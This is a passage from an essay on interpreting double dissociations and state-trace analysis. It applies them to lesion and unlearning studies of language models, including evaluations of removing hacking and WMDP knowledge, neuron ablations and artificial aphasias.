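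Plaut's network, a working example of Glymour's two-stage system, read 40 words. It mapped spelling to meaning and meaning to pronunciation, and a set of "clean-up" units pulled an approximate meaning towards the exact one. Removing connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words got more help from the clean-up units because they had more features of meaning, and abstract words depended more on the direct path from spelling to meaning.

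Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is largely about the word "module". The two sites contribute differently to reading, so the double dissociation correctly indicates that the network has two different things that can break. But it is misleading about what they are for, since a psychologist who saw only the scores would probably have labelled the sites "abstract words" and "concrete words".

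Those effects are also averages. Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so the deficits of two individual patients might be misleading even about which pathway was damaged.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. They made 1,065 separate lesions in it, each removing a random 3 percent of the connections. The lesions were all the same size, but their effects varied a great deal. Some left the network good at irregular nouns and poor at regular verbs, and others did the reverse. The results formed a rough bell curve for each kind of word, and the double dissociations came from the extremes.

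There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right. Each noun lost therefore lowered the score by 5 percent of its original level, and losing a few by chance could produce a striking deficit. The small number of nouns doesn't fully explain the variation, because scores also ranged widely on the more than 800 regular verbs. Some lesions even raised a score above its original level, which contradicts the assumption that damage never improves performance.

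Juola and Plunkett compare their simulation to a neurologist in an emergency ward. Most head injuries produce an unremarkable mixture of problems, and the neurologist writes up the few patients who look interesting. A researcher who tries a thousand ablations and reports the two with the cleanest results is selecting cases in the same way. Retesting both ablations on new questions would help. If each had only happened to affect particular questions in the original test, the difference should be smaller on the new ones.

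### Working backwards from the losses

Chater and Ganis's damaged circuit raises a different problem, because it had distinct parts but the double dissociation suggested the wrong ones. The circuit was a flip-flop, which stores one bit of computer memory. It could either repeat each incoming letter (a or b) or hold one letter and ignore the rest. Chater and Ganis damaged it in 30 ways. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both.

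The first half of the circuit controls whether a new letter gets in, and the second half is a loop that keeps the current letter going. Each task needs both halves. But a researcher would naturally infer from the lesions that the circuit has a part for repeating, a part for holding and a switch that chooses between them. Chater and Ganis argue that the lesion evidence would lead the researcher to reject the correct description, which implies that damage to either half should impair both tasks.

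They blame the assumption that a single quantity can measure how well a part works. One of the circuit's components, an AND gate, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A damaged gate might always output 0, always output 1, or copy one of its inputs. These faults affect the two tasks very differently, even when they leave the gate's output correct equally often. Neurons and attention heads can presumably also fail in more than one way. Setting a head's output to zero is only one kind of fault, and other kinds may have different effects.

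Glymour asks more generally whether any method could work out a mind's structure from patterns of lost and spared abilities. Glymour represents a mind as a diagram of parts joined by arrows and makes three generous assumptions: everyone has the same diagram before injury, every possible injury eventually turns up, and a method succeeds if it settles on the right diagram in the end, even if nobody can tell when it has.

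The pattern of abilities a patient loses and keeps can sometimes rule out a proposed structure. Suppose a person can hear or read a word and then say it or write it down, which makes four abilities. If all four go through one central part, and an ability disappears whenever any part of its route is missing, then no injury can remove exactly one of them. Cutting off hearing removes two, cutting off speech removes two, and destroying the centre removes all four. One patient who could do everything except write down heard words would therefore show that this structure is wrong. Glymour adds that any pattern of lost and preserved abilities can be informative, and that double dissociations have no special status among them.

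This changes if a part can be partly damaged. If writing down heard words demands the most from the central part, mild damage there will remove only that ability, so the patient's case no longer rules out the diagram. Glymour shows that partial damage makes even very simple diagrams impossible to tell apart, and calls the project "hopeless" unless researchers already know which abilities demand the most from each part.

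Davies and Coltheart both treat the argument from double dissociation as inference to the best explanation. Davies therefore replies that it is unreasonable to ask neuropsychology for a method guaranteed to find the right structure. Davies also quotes a textbook by Andy Ellis and Andy Young, which warns that after finding a double dissociation "there is a lot of work to be done" to determine what the two tasks share.

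This reply seems right, but accepting it means conceding a good deal, because the simulations have added serious alternatives to separate parts. Davies agrees and regards this as the simulations' main contribution. Glymour doesn't think neuropsychology is pointless either, but wants researchers to justify their claims about how much each ability demands from each part. Those claims are much easier to justify in a network, where a researcher can damage one part gradually and measure both abilities at every step.

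### Which of the three claims suffers?

These objections most weaken the claim that the two abilities rely on separable machinery. A crossover shows, at most, that two or more things in the model can go wrong and that the two abilities depend on them differently. Those things might be two parts that both abilities use, or two regions of a continuum. If the researcher used two different methods, the crossover might not show even that.

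A double dissociation supports a claim of selective loss better than a claim of separate parts, because selective loss concerns only performance. Plaut's lesions did impair one kind of word more than the other, whatever the reason. A claim of selective loss could still be wrong if both tasks depend on a single shared resource, which a crossover rules out, or if the lesion was picked from many and showed the pattern by chance, which random lesions and new questions can expose.

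A double dissociation doesn't support the claim that a capability is gone, so the objections do little to weaken that claim. Two gates like GUARD-IT's, one for hacking questions and one for biology questions, could produce a perfect crossover with all the knowledge still in the model.

Shared machinery would also matter to a developer who only needs the other abilities to survive. In the invented version of Glymour's example, rectangles needed 20 percent of the first stage. The damage that abolished ovals cut that stage from 100 percent to 40, so the system could still name rectangles perfectly but had lost most of its spare capacity. An edit to a language model could reduce the spare capacity for programming in the same way. Programming scores would look fine at first, but if somebody then compressed the model or edited it again, programming might fail much sooner than it would have in the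 original. The developer could check for this by applying the same mild, untargeted damage to both versions and seeing which loses its programming ability first.

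## How can a selective loss be told from a general one?

A crossover requires two damaged systems, but a developer who has just edited a model has only one. The other can be a copy of the same model, weakened without targeting any particular ability. If the edited model is worse than the weakened copy at hacking but better at other subjects, the edit did more than reduce a general ability. This reasoning comes from psychologists who thought ordinary dissociations were too easy to produce.

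### One quantity, one curve

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which is any nonmonotonic relation between performance on two tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, describe this pattern as one in which scores on the two tasks change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another.

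Researchers can look for such patterns with state-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. They plot one task's score against the other's, with one point for each condition. For a language model, each point would represent one version of the model.

Suppose that a single hidden quantity θ, such as general capability, determines both scores. Let x be the score on the target capability and y the score on the comparison ability:

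x = g₁(θ) and y = g₂(θ)

If x always rises with θ, each value of x corresponds to exactly one value of θ. We can therefore write θ = g₁⁻¹(x), and so

y = g₂(g₁⁻¹(x))

The comparison score is now a function of the target score. If y also rises with θ, every point must lie on one rising curve. The curve can bend in any way, so the two tasks don't have to be equally hard or equally fragile.

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that a model of this kind fits a set of points if and only if no two points cross over. The "only if" half repeats the crossover proof. For the "if" half, they take any set of points without a crossover and define θ as the sum of the two scores. If version A has a higher sum than version B, A cannot score lower than B on either task, because it would then have to score higher on the other, and the two would cross over. So neither score falls as θ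 rises, and one quantity can account for both.

The unlearning method GUARD-IT lowered both of Zephyr-7B's scores, though only slightly on MMLU. Since the original and altered models don't each outscore the other on one test, a single general loss could in principle explain the result. The same is true of any edit that lowers both scores, however unequal the drops are.

Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, conclude that a dissociation in which one score stays the same "sits on the fence" and has no value as evidence, because a slight change in that score would either make the result a crossover or make it fit a single curve, depending on the direction. This seems too harsh for a result like GUARD-IT's. General damage could explain that result only if hacking knowledge falls almost to chance before general knowledge begins to decline. That is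 possible, but it is easy to check by damaging the model and testing it.

### Drawing the curve for a language model

A general-degradation curve is the path that scores on two tests follow together as researchers weaken a model without a target. They could get the points by adding random noise to the parameters or by pruning random connections. They could also test earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) or smaller models from the same family. These invented scores show how the comparison works:

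| Version | Target capability | Comparison ability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60 | 65 |
| Generally weakened | 40 | 50 |
| Edited | 27 | 64 |

The weakened model scores lower than the intact one on both tests. Compared with the edited model, it scores 13 points higher on the target and 14 points lower on the comparison. This pattern is a reversed association, and no single resource can explain it. If both scores rose with a single resource, the edited model, which scored 27 on the target, would score at most 50 on the comparison ability, but it scored 64.

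The result could easily have been different. If light noise had lowered the target score to 30 and left the comparison score at 64, the edited model would have been close to the curve. The target capability would then be only the first to fail, and the developer would have no evidence that the edit did more than weaken the model overall.

The crossover doesn't identify what differs besides general capability. It could be hacking knowledge or only a gate like GUARD-IT's. The crossover also can't rule out that more than one extra thing changed, because two tests cannot distinguish two varying quantities from three. Ashby and Bamber point out that a third test could.

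Different kinds of weakening may also give different curves. Smaller models may never have learned rare facts, for example, while noise might damage rare and common knowledge more evenly. If the target is rare knowledge, the curve from smaller models could pass much closer to the edited model than the curve from noise does. A crossover with the noisy models would then rule out only the kind of damage that noise causes. To support a claim of selective loss, the edited model should have a lower target score than any of the curves gives at the same comparison score. If it lies between the curves, the claim is premature.

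Some recent unlearning papers plot curves that come close to this. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) varies the strength of several methods and plots WMDP accuracy against retained utility (performance on what the model should keep) for three model architectures. While WMDP accuracy was still high, every method kept about 97 to 99 percent of the original utility, and the methods were hard to tell apart. As the forgetting got stronger, they separated, and gradient ascent did the most collateral damage. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces its curves by changing w from 0.1 to 0.9 in

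(1 − w)·L_forget + w·L_retain

where the two L terms are the training penalties for failing to forget and failing to retain. It also compares the results with a model retrained from scratch.

Plots like these are much better than results from a single setting because readers can compare methods at the same level of forgetting. But every method plotted targets the material to be forgotten, so the curves can show only that one method is more selective than another. Adding a curve for an untargeted method would help show whether either is selective at all.

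*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PALU scored 93.0 percent for forgetting, but it halved the model's score on BBH, a test of general reasoning. RMU kept 99.2 percent of the model's utility but largely failed to remove the target knowledge. PALU's model lost more of both the target knowledge and its general ability, so more of the same damage could explain the difference.

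Combining the two scores into one number hides this problem. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) chooses settings by a measure that gives equal weight to the percentage change on the target test and the average percentage change on general tests. On such a measure, losing 50 percent of the target score and 20 percent of the general score rates the same as losing 30 percent of the target score and none of the general score. The first result might lie on the general-degradation curve. The paper also reports the change in general capability separately, which is the information a reader needs.

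### Disputes over state-trace analysis

Like the crossover proof, the method usually assumes that more of the hidden quantity never makes performance worse. Ashby and Bamber give a plausible exception, in which people sort pictures that vary in two features. In one task only the first feature matters, and in the other both matter equally. More attention to the first feature always helps with the first task, but it helps with the second only until attention is evenly split, and then it hurts. A single quantity, attention, can therefore produce a crossover.

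Dunn and colleagues reply that psychologists need this assumption anyway, because hardly any experiment could be interpreted if a score could fall as the ability behind it improved. Ashby and Bamber answer that state-trace analysis can do without the assumption, because one varying quantity still gives a single curve, even if the curve goes up and then down. Recognising such a curve takes many points, which are hard to collect when each one requires a group of volunteers. A researcher can collect them easily from a network by adding noise in small steps, and can then check whether either score ever rises as the damage grows.

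Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes can vary independently. Suppose a score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, even though increasing either process alone would always raise the score. Further training could affect a model similarly if it improved the model's handling of the test's format but eroded its knowledge. The number of training steps alone could then produce a crossover.

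The longest dispute is over whether the method can count mental systems. Ashby and Bamber say it cannot. Their example is a cannonball, whose flight depends on its speed and angle. One person might call the flight a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another might see two processes, one setting the speed and the other the direction, and a third might divide it into vertical and horizontal motion. All three would draw the same graph. Dunn and colleagues largely agree, and add that nobody has defined "system" well enough for any statistical method to count them. A crossover with the general-degradation curve therefore cannot settle whether an edited model has separable mechanisms.

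Researchers also disagree about what follows when all the points fit one curve. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed 16 datasets that psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning. Even under the most optimistic assumption about how little the scores varied, at most six departed significantly from a single curve. Stephens and colleagues concluded that many of the dissociations disappear under this test. Ashby and Bamber object that fitting one curve rules out a double dissociation but not a single dissociation.

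Both sides have a point, as some results from *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) illustrate. The study applied three unlearning methods, called KL, GD and NPO, to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured F1, a score for how well answers match the correct ones. Subtracting the reported drops from the original scores gives:

| Version | Material to forget | Material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 50.2 |
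| KL | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| GD | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| NPO | 26.9 | 34.4 |

The two scores fall together, except for a 0.3-point rise under KL that the study found indistinguishable from zero. The amount of damage alone could explain the whole table. NPO lowered one score by 22.9 points and the other by 15.8, which looks mostly like general damage.

The loss could still be partly selective. All three methods had the same target, so the specific loss and the general damage could have increased together. Dunn and colleagues call this functional dependence and recommend varying something else to break the link. Untargeted noise is the obvious choice here. If noise lowered both scores to 30, the noisy model would cross over with the NPO model, which would show that NPO was somewhat selective.

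### Sham edits

Even if the edited model crosses over with the noisy, pruned and smaller models, the target capability could still be fragile under any edit of the type used. RMU, for example, penalises changes in how the model processes the retain set, but it doesn't directly protect knowledge outside that set. If the retain set contains nothing like hacking, an RMU edit aimed at another subject might damage hacking knowledge too. Random noise would not reveal this, because it doesn't spare the retain set.

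A sham edit uses the same method at the same strength on an unrelated subject. For example, the developer might replace the hacking texts with the same amount of text on gardening. Suppose the real edit gives scores of 27 on hacking and 64 on the other test, as in the invented example. If the sham edit gives 57 and 64, the loss of hacking knowledge depended on the choice of texts. If it gives 29 and 64, the real edit was hardly specific to hacking, because nearly any edit of this kind would have destroyed that knowledge.

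Using the same settings for the sham edit as for the real one doesn't guarantee that both are equally strong. Gardening knowledge may be harder to remove than hacking knowledge, or the sham may barely have changed the model, so the developer should also test the sham on its own subject. An edit that removes as much biology knowledge as the real edit removes hacking knowledge, and leaves hacking knowledge intact, would be a convincing control. It would also fill in the missing row of the double dissociation. Several shams on different subjects would be better than one, since a single subject might have unusually little in common with hacking.

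*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses simpler controls in models trained on materials data. It divides a model's error on the deleted examples by a retrained model's error on them. This ratio was 0.932 for the unedited model and 0.930 after further training on the retained data alone. Gradient ascent raised it to 3.081, while error on general test data rose by 8.3 percent.

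Training on retained data alone is a useful control because it shows that extra training by itself did not cause the loss. It cannot show whether gradient ascent on some other set of examples would have had the same effect. To test that, the researchers would need to run gradient ascent on other examples as a sham treatment. The ratio of 3.081 also casts doubt on removal, because a model that had never seen the examples would have a ratio of 1.

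### Random lesions and matched tasks

For ablation, the closest equivalent to a sham edit is a random lesion of the same size. It can expose an effect that any lesion would have had, as it did for the hidden states in the study of syntax. But size is hard to define, because removing a similar number of parameters can do very different amounts of damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) zeroed about 1 percent of the parameters in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered across languages. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. When the lesion targeted the top 1 percent of parameters important to a single language, the model kept most of its overall function.

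Two lesions can remove similar numbers of parameters and do very different amounts of damage. A random lesion should at least match the targeted one in the layers it affects, the types of component, and the typical size of the weights or activations. Otherwise the chosen neurons may have a bigger effect just because they are more active, even if they have no special connection to the target capability.

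The researcher can also enlarge the random lesions until they lower the target score as much as the real lesion did. If the comparison score is much lower after the random lesions than after the real one, the real lesion was more selective than untargeted damage. Matching the number of neurons instead tests whether choosing those particular neurons made any difference. Both comparisons need many random lesions, because the effects of lesions of the same size can vary widely.

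The tasks also need to be matched. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, the original Llama model scored 49.8 on the material to forget and 50.2 on the material to keep, so a difference in starting scores cannot explain why one fell further. But equal starting scores don't guarantee that damage to the model would lower both equally. Similarly, performance on a harder maze wasn't always more sensitive to brain damage. A stricter approach is to add noise to the model and choose comparison questions whose scores fall at the same rate as those on the target questions. The researcher should then check the match on new noisy copies of the model, since some questions will have seemed well matched by luck.

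### Floors, ceilings and changes of scale

Most claims of selectivity compare the sizes of two drops, such as 17 points on one test and 1 on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned that a test score is interesting only for what it reflects about some underlying ability, and that conclusions depend on how the score relates to that ability. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, the same increase of 10 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40, but only about 14 minutes for a driver going 60.

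The same can happen with knowledge. Wagenmakers and colleagues use this function to relate the information in memory to the probability of recalling something:

P = 1 − exp(−(information/50)⁶)

On this function, dropping from 80 units of information to 70 leaves the score at practically 100 percent, while dropping from 60 to 50 lowers it from 95 to 63 percent. If the comparison ability started at 80 and the target at 60, an even loss of 10 units would look as if the target had been removed and the comparison ability had survived. Nobody knows the right function for a language model, but there is little reason to think it is a straight line.

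A crossover avoids this problem because it depends only on which model did better on each test. Stretching or squeezing a test's scale can shrink a 14-point lead to 2 points, but it can't change which model is ahead. This is why Loftus separated interactions that a change of scale can remove from those it can't.

Even a crossover is hard to detect at the bottom of a scale, because more damage won't make a model that is already guessing score much lower. Suppose an edited model scores 26 on hacking and 64 on the comparison ability, while a model with heavy noise added scores 25 and 40. Their hacking scores are too close to show a crossover. A milder dose of noise would be more useful. If it left the scores at 35 and 50, the two models would cross over clearly.

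A comparison ability can seem intact because the test is too easy to show the damage, which is called a ceiling effect. The psychologist Keith Laws found this problem in research on patients who seemed to have trouble naming living things but not objects, or the reverse. His *Illusions of Normality* (2005) reviewed 33 case studies and found that only seven had analysed the patient's scores against those of healthy people. According to his reply to critics, *Categories, Controls and Ceilings*, no study in the review had a healthy control group that scored below the ceiling.

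Suppose a patient names 70 percent of living things and 80 percent of objects, while healthy people would name 75 and 95 percent of the same pictures. The patient has lost 5 points on living things and 15 on objects, so the larger loss is in naming objects, even though the patient's score for living things is lower. If the pictures were so easy that healthy people scored 98 percent in both categories, their scores would hide any such difference in difficulty.

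Unlearning researchers always have the intact model for comparison, but they can still choose a test that is too easy for it. If the intact model gets 98 percent of the comparison questions right and the edited one gets 97, the edit may have done considerable damage that only harder questions would reveal. Laws recommends tests of graded difficulty, and *Categories, Controls and Ceilings* cites one on which patients with Alzheimer's disease scored 25 percent and healthy people 75. That test involves naming pictures with no answer options to guess from, so 25 percent is well above the floor, whereas on WMDP, which is multiple choice, guessing alone would give about that score.

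A crossover in accuracy may disappear when log loss is used instead, though rescaling accuracy cannot remove it. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranked the right option first, while log loss depends on how much probability the model gave that option. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore have very different log losses.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that after three rounds of unlearning by one method, a small GPT-2 model still scored 42.8 percent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 61,550. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so the loss was about 11. The two figures come from different tests, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole mismatch. Still, a reader who saw only the science score would have missed how badly the model was damaged.

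Log loss is also informative when accuracy has fallen to chance. A model that gives all four options equal probability has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If an edited model scores 26 percent with a loss well below that, it probably still has some of the knowledge. A loss far above 1.39 means that the model often assigns high probability to wrong answers, which is more like interference than missing knowledge.

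## What have selective lesions in neural networks shown?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* is one of the broadest studies to also test how each lesion affects other abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and reading computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about other people. Neuroscientists associate these four domains with different networks in the human brain, and the researchers asked whether language models divide them up similarly.

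### Finding the neurons

The study looked at neurons in the feed-forward layers, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. Lesioning them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once, using pairs of problems that are nearly identical but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The score for neuron i is

a_i = (z_i − z_i′) · ∂L/∂z_i

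Here z_i is the neuron's activation on the original problem and z_i′ is its activation on the altered one. L measures how strongly the model favors the original answer over the altered answer. The first factor is large if the neuron responds differently to the two problems, and the second is large if a small change in the neuron's activation would substantially change L. A neuron therefore scores close to zero if it responds to the change from 15 to 16 but has no influence on the answer, or if it influences the answer but responds identically to both problems.

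The score is an estimate because it assumes that the effect of changing a neuron grows linearly with the size of the change. Han and colleagues therefore also tested lesions. They took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons) and ran the model on problems from a different task. For each problem, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the altered version of that problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, but never tested a lesion on the task used to select its neurons.

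### A crossover between domains

Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results for each domain, in percentage points of accuracy lost, were:

| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
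| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The first and last columns compare different lesions on the same tasks, as a crossover requires. Losing language neurons hurt language tasks much more than losing other neurons did, and the same was true of formal neurons and formal tasks. The last column averages over three domains, but the gaps are so wide that language and formal reasoning almost certainly cross over. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because its two differences, though in the same direction, are not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

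The models started with similar accuracy in all four domains, averaging between 81 and 85 percent, which makes it less likely that one domain suffered more simply because it was harder. The crossover can rule out fragility as the explanation, which equal starting scores can't do.

In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, larger lesions were less selective. Lesioning 0.05 percent of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points in the targeted domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Lesioning 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The larger lesions also included neurons with lower scores, which tend to be less specialised, so the drop in selectivity need not mean that the domains share their most important neurons.

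The losses also depended on the replacement values, which pushed the model towards a mistake because they came from a problem with a different answer. When the researchers instead set the top 0.1 percent of neurons to zero, formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B fell by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 under the original method. Other domains fell by 0.7 points, so the loss was still selective. But if a developer deleted these neurons to remove formal reasoning, the model could still do most of it.

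### Do the neurons do the reasoning?

Tasks within a domain also tend to share a subject. For example, problems about people mention feelings, and problems about objects mention materials. Neurons could therefore be grouped by domain because they respond to the subject, even if they don't contribute to the reasoning.

Han and colleagues repeated the attribution analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 scored 77 percent on the language tasks but only 3 to 9 percent on the three kinds of reasoning. Chance was 25 percent because a model had to get both versions of a problem right. GPT-2 scored below chance on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its important neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The researchers concluded that this finer separation depends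 on a model being able to solve the problems.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If GPT-2 barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem, its attribution scores on that problem may be mostly noise, which would hide a grouping by subject as well as one by reasoning. The researchers also made no lesions in GPT-2 and compared only which neurons the tasks shared.

Their statistical controls are more informative. They measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, and after controlling for each, belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons. The standardised effect was between 0.38 and 0.47 for three of the measures, but only 0.14 for the fourth, which used a model built to compare the meanings of whole sentences. Subject matter therefore probably explains some of the grouping, though apparently not all of it.

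Some of the "formal reasoning" neurons may just help the model write numbers, because attribution patching scored neurons at the last position before the answer and nine of the twenty formal tasks were arithmetic. Several of the arithmetic tasks were also very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. Results for pairs of tasks with different answer formats would show how much the format matters. The study gives good evidence that language and formal reasoning can be impaired separately, but weaker evidence that the chosen neurons carry out the reasoning.

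### Language lesions that stop everything

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result for language in *The LLM Language Network*. Using a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units whose responses to the sentences most exceeded their responses to the made-up words. In ten models, they zeroed up to 1 percent of the units, chosen this way, and compared the results with zeroing the same number of random units.

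Zeroing as little as 0.125 percent of the units caused a clear drop on three language benchmarks, while random lesions of that size had little effect. With 1 percent of its language units zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". After a random lesion, it completed the sentence normally.

A person with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that language models show no such separation. A model without its language units cannot understand a question, so it cannot do any task given in words. Because the lesion impairs these other tasks along with language, it gives no double dissociation.

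In the study of 46 tasks, by contrast, language lesions lowered performance in other domains by only about half a point. The two studies probably disagree because they used different contrasts to select units. A contrast between sentences and made-up words picks out units involved in almost any part of reading, while one between "the key is" and "the keys are" picks out neurons that help choose a verb's form, and a model can lose some of those and still do arithmetic. The lesions also differed in size and location. A claim to have removed "language" or "hacking" from a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which contrast defined the capability.

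AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units, by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social units, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Lesions to the reasoning units had a specific effect in only three of ten models, and lesions to the social units in only four. The social comparison used just ten stories of each kind, so it may have identified the wrong units. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be more specialised.

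### Symptoms in place of scores

Two studies from 2026 describe damaged models by their symptoms, as a clinician might describe a patient with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage). In one, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues set weights to zero in one component of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model then checked the damaged models' answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning, repetition and broken grammar.

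The researchers compared attention lesions with feed-forward lesions of the same severity in the same layer. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of answers after attention lesions and 59.4 percent after feed-forward lesions, so the overall damage was similar, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while attention lesions were relatively more likely to disturb fluency and the sound structure of words.

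This does not clearly show that the two lesions have opposite effects. The overall distance between the symptom profiles, the square root of the summed squared differences, was 3.73 percentage points. Roll and colleagues list six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward lesions, by 0.87 to 2.20 points. If these figures are differences from attention lesions, they account for nearly all of that distance, so no symptom can have been more common after attention lesions by more than about 0.8 points. The best evidence for opposite effects is that the profiles still differed when the researchers matched lesions by their total number of symptoms. With equal totals, a lesion that produces more of one symptom must produce less of another.

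Even so, the differences are averages over many lesions, and one symptom can mask another. For example, an answer that repeats one word eighty times has little room for bad grammar. Masking is a less likely explanation for the contrast, however, because the contrast remained when the researchers excluded repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers. The study supports a small difference in how two types of component fail, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could remove one linguistic ability and keep the rest.

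*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to sort texts into five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder aphasias combined, and nonsense of a kind that only damaged models produce. They then disabled attention heads one after another until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half, and restored any heads that didn't need to be disabled. They found such a lesion in 38 of 42 combinations of model, storytelling task and target type. Experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers.

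If one lesion makes a model sound like a patient with Broca's aphasia and another makes it sound like a patient with Wernicke's, that does not establish a double dissociation, because the classifier's five probabilities add up to one. A text with a probability above one half for Broca's must have a probability below one half for Wernicke's, so the scores for any two successful lesions will cross over. The experiment would have to score grammar and meaning separately to show that each lesion spared something.

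The search is also a problem because it tried many sets of heads and kept those that gave the desired result. This is more systematic than picking two interesting cases from a thousand random lesions, but the risk is similar. The search's success rate shows that a free search will usually find a lesion with the desired effect. A useful control would train the classifier on randomly assigned patient groups and measure how often the same search succeeded. The study also found that the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped a good deal.

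### Neurons or directions?

Lesioning individual neurons can also fail to separate two capabilities that are separable. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a matters only for task A and b only for task B. Silencing either neuron harms performance on both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is a, and half their difference is b, so a researcher can use these combinations to remove a without changing b.

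Saha, Bergen and Khosla built *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* around this idea. They multiply a network's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

To lesion task A, they set z_A to zero and convert the activations back with the inverse of Q. Q can be one of three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can separate the tasks only if the tasks use different neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations, which is enough for the example above. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew them. This is necessary if the two neurons' activations are a + b and b, because the directions for a and b are then 45 degrees apart and no rotation can line them up with separate axes.

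Their double dissociation index combines four drops in accuracy:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the drops that each lesion causes on the task it targets, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the tasks that the lesions should spare. The index is the smaller of S₁ and S₂ minus the larger of C₁ and C₂, so a strong result from one lesion cannot offset a weak result from the other.

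One of their experiments used small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. The networks saw moving coloured dots, in effect, and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The results, averaged over ten networks, were:

| Lesion | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
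| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the motion lesion removed nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion. The last row shows that the two tasks still have something in common, since removing the rest of the activations damaged both about equally.

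Any index above zero implies a crossover. Each lesion must hurt its own task more than the other lesion does, because even the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended one. But a crossover can also occur when the index is zero. For example, the intended losses could be 50 points on the first task and 30 on the second, and the unintended losses 40 and 10. The four separate scores are therefore more informative than the index.

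### The same tasks at different levels

The clearest contrast between neurons and directions comes from networks that learned 11 tasks each. Saha and colleagues compared two of the tasks. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with the softplus activation function, whose outputs are always positive, and some with tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. The double dissociation index was:

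| Lesion based on | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

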